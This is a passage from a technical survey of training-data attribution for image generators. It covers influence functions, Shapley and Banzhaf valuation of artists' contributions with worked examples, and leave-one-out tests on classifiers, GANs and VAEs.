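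Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF good enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples. But an illustrator who asks what a model would have produced without a portfolio is asking about a model that never saw it, which may differ from an adjusted copy of the existing model. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates for groups against the PBRF instead of retraining, so close agreement there would not show that the estimates predict the results of leave-out retraining.

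### The target as a distribution over training runs

Retraining noise may also explain the low correlations with retraining, since Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat a trained model as a random draw and argue that an attribution method should predict how the distribution of models shifts, but need not match any particular run. Because the effect of one example is small relative to the noise, they consider a low correlation with single runs weak evidence about whether influence functions work. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) groups this work with that of Bae and colleagues because both separate the quantity to be estimated from the method of estimating it.

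The distributional view also leads to a derivation without a unique minimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the training steps themselves and which other researchers have also used for GANs. In ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$, let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights at step $t$ with respect to $w$. It follows the rule

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_k).$$

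If the weights converge, $r$ stops changing when $H r = \nabla \ell$, which is the influence formula again. In the five-number example, with a step size of one half and weights already at the mean, $r$ goes from 0 to −3, −4.5 and −5.25 and approaches −6. Dividing by $N = 5$ gives the same −1.2 as before.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues proved a version of this for random batches and losses with many minima. The formula applies at whichever local minimum a training run reaches. Adding $\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell$ to the weights of many trained models therefore gives approximate samples of the models that training without the example would produce. A second proof reaches the same formula by treating the final weights as draws from a Boltzmann distribution, which concentrates on the lowest-loss weights as its temperature falls.

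These results require the step sizes to shrink in a particular way and the run to converge quickly enough to a minimum. The example's gradient must also not point along directions in which the training loss is completely flat, or the response grows without limit. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled estimates and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller steps. In another experiment, influence functions identified MNIST digits whose removal would make a small classifier vary less from run to run, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

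No one has shown that a large diffusion model meets these conditions. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues trained their ArtBench model on 50,000 artworks using an adaptive optimiser and a fixed number of steps, neither of which the theorem covers. The theorem also concerns the effect of slightly lowering an example's weight. Using it to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely is still an extrapolation, and removing a whole portfolio requires a larger one.

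## Defining and computing Shapley values for training data

A Shapley value scores a whole portfolio without extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight. The calculation uses no derivatives and works for groups of any size, but computing the exact value requires training a model for every combination of contributors.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, applied the rule to training data, treating data sources as the players and a model's performance as the gain. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits these two papers with pioneering this use. Jia and colleagues needed a way to divide payments among patients in a market they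 were building with a large US hospital, where analysts would pay to train models on the patients' records.

### The formula and its axioms

Imagine that $n$ contributors join a training set one after another, and that someone trains a new model after each arrival. A contributor's marginal gain is the rise in utility when its images join. This gain depends on who came before, so the Shapley value averages it over all $n!$ orders of arrival:

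$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the utility of a model trained only on the contributors in $S$, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of contributors who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same contributors ahead of $i$, and grouping them gives the more common form

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big],$$

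where $N$ is the set of all contributors. Every subset size has the same total weight, $1/n$, which the subsets of that size share equally.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the utility of the model trained on everyone, minus the utility of a model trained on no one.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same gain to every subset of the others have equal values.
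- Dummy player: a contributor who adds the same amount $c$ to every subset has the value $c$, which is zero for someone who never adds anything.
- Linearity: if a utility is a weighted sum of two others, each contributor's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.

Ghorbani and Zou left out efficiency, and wrongly stated that the other conditions fix the formula up to a constant and that leave-one-out effects violate them. Leave-one-out effects satisfy symmetry, dummy player and linearity. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) explains that a family of rules called semivalues satisfies these three axioms, and that only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. The claim that Shapley values are uniquely fair therefore depends on accepting efficiency.

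*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticizes the dummy-player axiom for relying on additive contributions, when training examples often interact. For image generators, the axiom may rarely apply directly, since few contributors would add exactly the same amount to every subset.

### Three artists, two of them near-duplicates

Suppose three artists, A, B and C, supply the training images, and the utility is a made-up quality score. A and B paint almost identical pictures. An untrained model scores 0. A model trained on A alone or B alone scores 60, and one trained on C alone scores 30. A and B together reach 70, either of them with C reaches 90, and all three reach 100. The artists can be added to the training set in six possible orders.

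| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 35, 35 and 30, which sum to 100. The leave-one-out effects are 10, 10 and 30, which sum to 50. Removing either A or B lowers the score by 10 because the other remains. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) object to leave-one-out payments because two owners of nearly identical data could both receive nothing, although the model depends on having one of the two datasets.

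As predictions of what happens after a removal, however, the Shapley values do worse in most cases.

| Artists removed | Actual drop in utility | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| A and C | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| B and C | 40 | 65 | 40 |

Leave-one-out effects mispredict the loss only when both near-duplicates are removed together. Shapley values predict the loss correctly in that case but overstate it in four others. This is because they divide credit for the finished model, and a contributor who is easy to replace can still deserve a good deal of credit.

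Summed Shapley values can even rank subsets in the wrong order. The sums are 70 for A and B and 65 for A and C, but the models trained on those pairs score 70 and 90. Jia and colleagues' formula for the difference between two Shapley values explains the error. A model trained on A alone scores 30 more than one trained on C alone. When B is already in the training set, adding C gives a score 20 higher than adding A. The Shapley value averages these two comparisons, which puts A 5 ahead of C, but only the second comparison matters for a pair that includes B.

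When contributors overlap, even accurate Shapley estimates can have a low linear datamodeling score (LDS), which ranks subsets by their summed scores. On the three possible pairs, the exact Shapley values would have an LDS of −1, the worst possible. Scores of 35, 35 and 55 would predict all three pairs perfectly, but they sum to 125 and so violate efficiency.

### Choosing a utility for an image generator

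For a classifier, the usual utility is accuracy on held-out examples. Ghorbani and Zou used this utility to look for mislabelled training examples in three datasets and found them among the examples with the lowest Shapley values. On two of the three models, leave-one-out effects identified mislabelled examples about as well as random inspection.

Ghorbani and Zou also treated 22 British health centres as contributors to models that predict disease. One centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suggest this was because age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but patients diagnosed at Nottingham were not significantly older than the rest. They stress that a dataset's value depends on the utility, the training algorithm and the other data.

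For image generators, the choice of utility is much wider. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* uses a different utility for each of its three datasets.

| Utility | A model scores highly when | Images generated per model |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | A classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes | 10,240 |
| Diversity | The images spread evenly over 20 clusters of similar faces | 1,024 |
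| Aesthetic score | The 90th percentile of predicted visual appeal is high | 50 |

The Inception Score is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's label probabilities for each image, $p(y \mid x)$, and their average over all images, $p(y)$. Diversity is the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of images in cluster $k$. It is 0 if all images fall into the same cluster and about 3.0 if they are spread evenly over all 20 clusters. The aesthetic score depends only on about the best five of 50 images, so a different sampling seed could change it noticeably.

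Different contributors can receive high Shapley values under these utilities. For example, a contributor of blurred but unusual portraits might raise diversity but lower the aesthetic score. If the utility is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a helpful contributor has a negative Shapley value unless one flips the sign, because lower FID is better.

The formula also works with a measurement on a single picture. Wang and colleagues use the log-probability that a model trained on the contributors in $S$ would generate the picture $x$:

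$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}.$$

Here $p_\emptyset$ belongs to a base model trained only on public-domain images. With this choice, linearity means that a contributor's values for a thousand pictures add up to its value for the whole collection. FID is not a sum over pictures, because it depends on the mean and covariance of all the images together.

### The untrained model and the number of runs

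The formula also needs $v(\emptyset)$, the utility with no contributors. For a generator trained from scratch, this is the score of an untrained network, which outputs noise. For a fine-tuned generator, it is the score of the base model.

The choice of $v(\emptyset)$ changes the contributors' shares of the total but never their ranking, because $v(\emptyset)$ enters every contributor's value with the same weight, $1/n$. If the untrained model in the three-artist example scored −200 instead of 0, each value would increase by about 67, to 102, 102 and 97. C's share would rise from 30% to 32%, and the three artists would look almost equal. A very poor baseline, such as pure noise, can hide differences between contributors. Subtracting a constant from every utility, including $v(\emptyset)$, doesn't change any contributor's value, so Wang and colleagues can drop the denominator from their formula.

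Evaluating each subset requires one training run and one round of image generation. *An Efficient Framework* puts the time to generate 50,000 images, a usual number for quality scores, at about five days on one graphics processor. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) report in *SurrogateSHAP* that each subset takes 234 minutes with full retraining, for small CIFAR photographs from 20 contributors. At that rate, evaluating all 1,048,576 subsets of the contributors would take 467 years.

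One way to reduce the computation is to do less work for each subset, for example by briefly fine-tuning a smaller copy of the model instead of retraining it, or by generating from the full model with only the chosen contributors' prompts. The other is to estimate the values from fewer subsets.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator draws random orders of contributors and averages each contributor's gains. Each order takes $n$ training runs and gives one gain for every contributor. The gains within an order sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after a single order, even if they are inaccurate. For example, with only the order A, C, B, the three artists' estimates are 60 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C.

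Jia and colleagues give a number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy. For a utility with range $r$, it is

$$m = \frac{2 r^2 n}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error over all the values together and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 20 contributors, a utility between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 27,000 orders and 535,000 training runs, roughly half the number of possible subsets. The bound covers the worst case, and real utilities may need far fewer.

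Ghorbani and Zou shorten each order by stopping training once the model's performance is within a small tolerance of its performance on the full data, and they set the remaining gains to zero. This suits thousands of individual examples, because those added late usually contribute little, but it is riskier with a few large contributors. In the three-artist example, a tolerance of 15 would lower the values of A and B from 35 to about 32 and leave C's unchanged, because it would discard the gain of 10 whenever A or B came last.

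Jia and colleagues also propose an estimator based on group testing. It trains models on random subsets and uses each result to estimate the differences between all pairs of contributors, so the number of training runs grows as $n(\log n)^2$ instead of $n^2 \log n$. They suggest influence functions as a faster heuristic for large models, but give no guarantee on the error.

### KernelSHAP as constrained least squares

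Lundberg and Lee developed KernelSHAP in 2017 to explain which input features mattered to a prediction. *An Efficient Framework* uses it for contributors. The method treats Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression that predicts a subset's utility by adding up its members' scores. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) traces this form of the Shapley value to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The values solve

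$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset),$$

with the weights

$$\mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

KernelSHAP's weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the method turns these two cases into exact constraints, and that Lundberg and Lee proved the solution over all subsets equals the Shapley values.

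In the three-artist example, the six subsets other than the empty and full sets each have weight one third, and the solution is again 35, 35 and 30. The regression fits C alone and the pair A and B exactly, but underestimates the other four subsets by 25 each. No other scores that sum to 100 have a smaller weighted squared error, so the Shapley values are the best additive fit by this measure, though that fit can still be poor when contributors overlap.

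In practice, KernelSHAP draws $M$ subsets with probabilities proportional to $\mu(S)$ and solves an unweighted regression on them under the same constraint. The draws favour very small and very large subsets. With 20 contributors, about 30% of them contain either one contributor or all but one. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution in closed form:

$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right).$$

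Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which contributors are in a subset, $\hat A$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the sampled subsets, and $\hat b$ is the average of $z$ times the subset's utility above $v(\emptyset)$. The fraction adjusts the ordinary regression solution so that the values sum to the total. The regression uses all the trained models at once, so each model helps estimate every contributor's value.

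The average of $zz^\top$ depends only on the sampling probabilities, so one can calculate it exactly. Covert and Lee showed that this makes the estimate unbiased. However, over 250 repetitions on a census income prediction task, the original version, which estimates the average from the sampled subsets, had almost no bias and considerably lower variance, so they recommend it. They also recommend pairing each sampled subset with its complement, which reduced the variance further. For a generator, pairing means training one model on a subset of contributors and another on all the others.

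### Exact values from fitted trees

A decision tree can represent the overlap between A and B, which a sum of individual scores can't. Lu and colleagues train gradient-boosted trees to predict a subset's utility from which contributors it includes. They then use the TreeSHAP algorithm to calculate the exact Shapley values of the fitted trees.

Two small trees reproduce all eight utilities in the three-artist example. One checks for A and B and returns 0 if neither is present, 60 if exactly one is, and 70 if both are. The other adds 30 if C is present. By linearity, each artist's Shapley value in the combined model is the sum of their values in the two trees. A and B are interchangeable in the first tree, so each gets half of the 70, or 35, while C gets 30 from the second. The same reasoning makes larger trees manageable, because a branch that checks four contributors involves only those four,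 however many others there are.

The Shapley values are exact for the trees' predictions, but those predictions may be wrong for subsets that no one has evaluated. Lu and colleagues tested this on artificial games with ten players, where they could calculate the true values. In games with interactions among up to three players, the error with 512 subsets was 0.010 for the trees and 0.085 for KernelSHAP. In purely additive games, KernelSHAP also worked well.

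Ten players have only 1,024 subsets, and the trees had half that many samples. For the 20 CIFAR contributors, Lu and colleagues used 600 samples, or less than 0.06% of the possible combinations. The artificial games show that trees can capture interactions, but not how accurate the values are at that much lower coverage.

### The dispute over efficiency

Efficiency is appealing when values decide payments. If the three-artist model earned $100, payments based on Shapley values would be $35, $35 and $30, while payments based on leave-one-out effects would leave half the money undistributed. Jia and colleagues call the axiom "group rationality", because a rational group would expect to share out everything it earned. *An Efficient Framework* defends the axiom for similar reasons, but accepts that it may not matter when the aim is only to find harmful data.

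*Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that machine learning doesn't need the axiom that the values sum to the total utility, and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) makes the same argument. A utility such as accuracy is rarely an amount of money, so there is little reason to divide it exactly among the data points. Many uses need only a ranking, which doesn't change when every value is multiplied by the same positive constant.

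The objection applies to royalties too. Wang and colleagues propose paying each owner in proportion to its Shapley value, with negative values set to zero. They concede that efficiency loses its meaning when only ratios matter. One could rescale the positive scores from any other rule to match the revenue in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest semivalues might be a good alternative.

Semivalues differ in how much weight they give to subsets of each size. A leave-one-out effect uses only the gain from joining everyone else. The Banzhaf value, the main rival to Shapley, gives every subset equal weight:

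$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\,\big].$$

For the three artists, the Banzhaf values are also 35, 35 and 30, because only two of them overlap. The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when more contributors overlap. If three artists supplied identical pictures and any one artist's pictures were enough for a score of 60, their Shapley values would be 20 each and their Banzhaf values 15 each. The Banzhaf values would sum to 45, leaving a quarter of the utility unassigned.

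Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value because it is less sensitive to retraining noise. With 20 contributors, the Shapley formula gives the gain from training on one contributor's images alone as much weight as it gives, in total, to the 92,378 gains from adding those images to nine other contributors' images. An unlucky seed in that one training run therefore directly affects the Shapley value, whereas the Banzhaf value gives every gain equal weight.

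The theoretical comparison uses a "safety margin", the smallest disturbance to the utilities that could reverse the order of two clearly different contributors. For 20 contributors, the formulas give relative margins of 1 for leave-one-out, 13 for Shapley and 512 for Banzhaf. These figures exaggerate the practical difference, because the margin measures the combined error over all of the roughly one million utilities. If each utility had an independent error of typical size 1, the combined error would be about 1,024.

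The experiments also favour the Banzhaf value when noise is high. Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. But each player was a single image used to train a classifier, and the effect of one image is tiny compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues expect noise to matter much less when each player supplies a whole collection.

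The Banzhaf value's more stable rankings did not always lead to better results. Across 13 classification datasets, weighting the training examples by their Banzhaf values gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on 11. For finding mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value came first on only six, and the Shapley value outperformed it on four.

The Banzhaf value is also simple to estimate. One trains models on random subsets in which each contributor has a 50% chance of inclusion, then takes the average utility of the models that include a contributor and subtracts the average of those that don't. Across all eight subsets, the average is 80 with artist A and 45 without, a difference of 35. Each model is used to estimate every contributor's value, and Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this form. On handwritten digits, the Banzhaf rankings stabilized faster than those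 from random orders or group testing, though that comparison did not include KernelSHAP.

Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf value protects honest contributors from people who register duplicate work, which Wang and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for their royalty scheme. Suppose two artists supply identical portfolios, and either portfolio is worth 60 alone, as are both together. Each artist has a value of 30 under both rules. If one of them registers a copy under another name, the three entries have Shapley values of 20 each, so the copier's total rises to 40 and the honest artist's value falls to 20. Under Banzhaf, the entries have values of 15 each, and the copier's total stays at 30. But if payments are proportional to the values, the copier's share rises from half to two thirds under either rule.

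## Tests that remove one training image at a time

Researchers first compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining on classifiers, where they still disagree about the results.

### Close agreement on small classifiers

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression model to recognise the ten MNIST digits from 55,000 images. They picked a test digit that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images whose removal was predicted to raise or lower its loss the most. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies the assumptions of the influence formula, because its loss has a single minimum and training can reach it.

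Koh and Liang's second test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights and a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite. The formula requires a positive definite Hessian, so they added damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by training for another 30,000 steps from the trained weights without the image, instead of retraining from scratch. This takes less computation and tends to keep the new model close to the old one.

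### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger networks, again continuing training from the trained weights. They chose two test images for each network, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

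| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 images, a rank correlation below about 0.31 could be due to chance. By that standard, the ResNet-50 scores had no demonstrable relation to the retraining results in three of the four cases.

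Weight decay had a large effect in some settings. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, a tiny network had a rank correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay and 0.51 when trained without it. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay on the highest-loss image, at 0.73 and 0.69.

For the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images near the 30th percentile of the scores. The scores in the second group varied less, which would lower the correlation even if each score were equally accurate. Tests that remove only the top-ranked images can therefore make a method look better than it is on the rest of the training set.

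On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. To test each image, Basu and colleagues removed it and trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data). When they trained for two more epochs on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The effect of the extra training could therefore outweigh the effect of removing one image, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the scores' accuracy. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

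In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found that neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the correlation, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. With MNIST and CIFAR-10, though, the correlations again fell sharply as the networks grew.

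Epifano and colleagues suspected that the retraining procedure was at fault. As they continued training without one example, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its original minimum. They also criticised rank correlation as a measure, because it was about 0.85 in two of their experiments even though the predicted changes closely followed the actual ones in only one. They concluded that the tests were too flawed to show that influence functions were inaccurate. The same flaws would also prevent the tests from confirming their accuracy.

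The 2022 study by Bae and colleagues, which found that influence functions predict something other than the result of retraining, supports part of each position. In logistic regression, all five sources of mismatch were small. In a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, stronger weight decay reduced all five, much as Basu and colleagues had found, but depth had no strong effect. Basu and colleagues also reported similar results whether the reference model was retrained from scratch or trained further from the existing weights, but Bae and colleagues found that this difference was one of the main sources of mismatch.

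### Why a GAN breaks the formula

The influence formula starts from the gradient of the loss on a training image. In a GAN, the generator's loss has no term for individual training images, so applying the formula to the generator alone would give every image a score of zero.

The generator and discriminator each minimise their own loss while the other network changes, so no single Hessian describes the pair. The generator's loss also depends on how well the discriminator performs, so a lower loss may only mean that the discriminator has become worse.

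In *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) avoid the influence function formula by tracking how removing an image changes the model over the training steps. They also measure the effect on an image quality score, such as the Inception Score or FID, instead of on the loss.

### Tracing a removal through both networks

Let $\theta = (\theta_G, \theta_D)$ hold the weights of the generator and the discriminator. Step $t$ uses a batch $S_t$ of real images and a set of random codes for the generator. Let $g_t(\theta)$ contain the gradient of each network's own loss with respect to its own weights. If both networks update at once, then

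$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - B_t\, g_t(\theta^t),$$

where $B_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the two learning rates, $\eta_G$ and $\eta_D$.

Now imagine running the training again with the same starting weights, batches and codes, but omitting image $x_j$ whenever it comes up. Let $\delta_t$ be the weights in this second run minus the weights in the first. Just after the first step that would have used $x_j$, only the discriminator differs:

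$$\delta = \frac{\eta_D}{|S_t|}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \nabla_{\theta_D} f_D(x_j) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $f_D(x_j)$ is the image's term in the discriminator's loss and $|S_t|$ is the number of images in the batch. In later steps that do not use $x_j$, a linear approximation of the gradients gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - B_t J_t)\,\delta_t, \qquad J_t = \begin{pmatrix} J_{GG} & J_{GD} \\ J_{DG} & J_{DD} \end{pmatrix}.$$

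The matrix $J_t$ is the joint Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of both networks' gradients with respect to both sets of weights. Its top row determines what happens to the generator:

$$\delta_{G,t+1} \approx (I - \eta_G J_{GG})\,\delta_{G,t} - \eta_G J_{GD}\,\delta_{D,t}.$$

Removing a training image affects the generator through the block $J_{GD}$, which measures how the generator's gradient changes when the discriminator's weights change. If training uses the image several times, each use adds its own contribution, and the same rule carries each contribution forward to the end of training.

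A GAN with two weights, $g$ and $d$, shows how omitting a training example affects the generator through the discriminator. The generator always outputs the number $g$, and the discriminator gives any number $x$ the rating $dx$. The discriminator's loss is its rating of the generated number minus its average rating of the real ones, and the generator's loss is $-dg$. Suppose a batch holds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and both learning rates are 0.1. Omitting the 10 removes the term $-10d/5$ from the discriminator's loss, so after one step $d$ is 0.2 lower than it would have been, while $g$ is the same. In the next step, $g$ rises by $0.1d$, which is 0.02 less than if the 10 had been included. After one more step, $g$ is 0.04 lower.

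The predicted change in quality is $u^\top \delta_T$, where $\delta_T$ is the change in weights at the final step $T$ and $u$ is the gradient of the quality score with respect to all the weights. The entries of $u$ for the discriminator's weights are zero. The Inception Score and FID both depend on the generated images through a differentiable classifier, so the chain rule gives the gradient through the pixels to the generator's weights. In Shapley terms, the quality score is a utility of the whole model.

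The calculation runs backwards from the last step. It multiplies $u^\top$ by $I - B_t J_t$ at each step, and for each image in the batch it adds

$$\frac{\eta_D}{|S_t|}\, u_D^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_D} f_D(x_j)$$

to that image's score. One backward pass therefore scores every training image. It never needs to store $J_t$, because $u^\top J_t$ is the gradient of a single number, the inner product of $u$ and $g_t$. It does need the weights, batches and random codes saved from every step it covers. The derivation applies only to plain stochastic gradient descent, and Terashita and colleagues left its extension to the popular Adam optimiser for future work.

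### Removing 200 examples from a GAN's training set

Terashita and colleagues tested the estimator on two GANs, each trained on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs. One learned a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, and the other learned MNIST digits. They evaluated the digit GAN with the Inception Score and FID, both computed using a classifier trained on MNIST. They evaluated the other GAN by the average log-likelihood of real data under a smoothed version of the generated distribution.

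They chose 200 training examples at random, predicted the effect of removing each one, and measured the true effect by rerunning the training steps without it. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples the two rankings put in the same order. They also used the Jaccard index to compare the predicted and true sets of 20 critical examples, each made up of the ten examples with the largest positive effects and the ten with the largest negative effects. The Jaccard index divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 20 out of 200 would share about two examples, for an index of about 0.05.

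Agreement was significantly better than chance for all three quality scores, except in the overlap for the Inception Score when the estimate covered all 50 epochs. Accuracy fell as the estimate covered more epochs, because each step adds another linear approximation.

The estimator was most accurate in tests that removed an example only from the end of training. When the estimate covered one epoch, the rerun omitted the example from only the last epoch, so the GAN had already seen it 49 times. Only the 50-epoch test measured the full leave-one-out effect, and the estimator was least accurate there.

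The reruns also reused the original starting weights, batches and random codes. This removes most of the retraining noise, so a single rerun can measure the effect of one example. But the result describes that training run, and removing the same example could have a different effect with another seed.

### Removing the harmful images

In the second experiment, Terashita and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to improve a GAN. They trained the GAN on 50,000 MNIST digits for 20 epochs, identified harmful images by tracing back one epoch, and reran that last epoch without them. The table shows the average change in FID on test data over 15 seeds, where negative numbers are improvements.

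| How they chose the images | 5,000 removed | 25,000 removed | 45,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on FID | −0.19 | −0.38 | +0.23 |
| Influence on the discriminator's loss | −0.13 | −0.15 | +0.34 |
| Outlier detection | +0.10 | +1.09 | +6.99 |
| At random | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Removing half the images by their influence on FID improved the model, while removing half at random changed almost nothing. Removing outliers made it worse. Choosing images by their influence on FID also improved the Inception Score, and choosing them by their influence on the Inception Score improved FID. These FID values come from a small digit classifier, so they can't be compared with values from other studies.

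Most of the harmful images were not defective. When the generator drew the digit 1 too often, many of the images with harmful scores were 1s. After the harmful images were removed, some of the random codes that had produced 1s produced other digits. With another seed, many 7s had harmful scores instead. Whether an image was harmful therefore depended on which digits that training run overproduced. The removals improved variety, but individual digits did not look sharper.

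### VAE-TracIn

A VAE has a loss term for every training image, so the influence formula applies in principle. However, Kong and Chaudhuri found Koh and Liang's method inaccurate on VAEs, possibly because the Hessian calculation was unstable (*Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, 2021). They used TracIn instead, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020.

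A training step on image $x$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(x)$, which changes the loss on another image $z$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)^\top\nabla\ell(z)$. TracIn adds up these inner products at $C$ saved points in training, leaving out the step size:

$$\text{score}(x, z) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \nabla\ell(x;\theta_c)^\top\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_c).$$

A positive score means training on $x$ lowered the loss on $z$. For a VAE, the loss is an average over the random codes the encoder could produce, so TracIn averages the gradient over sampled codes. Unlike the GAN estimator, TracIn does not track how later training steps enlarge or shrink each change.

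Kong and Chaudhuri first checked whether each training image had the highest score for itself. Among 128 images, this was true for over 99% on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. When they trained a separate VAE on each CIFAR-10 class, the figure rose to 99.8%, and they suggested that the VAE for all ten classes had underfitted. Because the score is an inner product, another image can score higher only if its gradient is longer, apart from sampling error. The check can therefore reveal a few dominant images but provides little information about the effects of removing them.

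An image's self-influence is its score for itself. High self-influence went with high loss, and these images were hard to recognise or had strong contrast. The link with loss is partly built into the method, because self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, and badly reconstructed images tend to have long gradients. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training point, shows a similar pattern. In that method, an exact formula gives the effect of removing a point, and isolated points have the highest self-influence.

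High self-influence can help identify images that do not belong in a dataset. Kong and Chaudhuri added 1,000 images of handwritten characters from another dataset to MNIST and 1,000 celebrity faces to CIFAR-10, then ranked all the images by self-influence. The area under the detection curve was 0.887 for the characters and 0.760 for the faces, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On MNIST, about 80% of the training images that most helped the model with a test digit showed the same digit. About 40% of the images that most hurt it also showed the same digit, often in a very different handwriting style. Having similar content therefore doesn't reveal whether an image helped.

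In their main experiments, Kong and Chaudhuri compared VAE-TracIn scores with losses, labels and distances, but not with the results of retraining. They note that their findings on self-influence agree with concurrent work by van den Burg and Williams, who retrained VAEs on different parts of the data. That agreement supports self-influence as a sign of unusual images, but it doesn't support the scores between different images.

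### One image against the noise

Researchers rarely test attribution for diffusion models by removing one image at a time. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls the computation typically infeasible, and the effect of one image may be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

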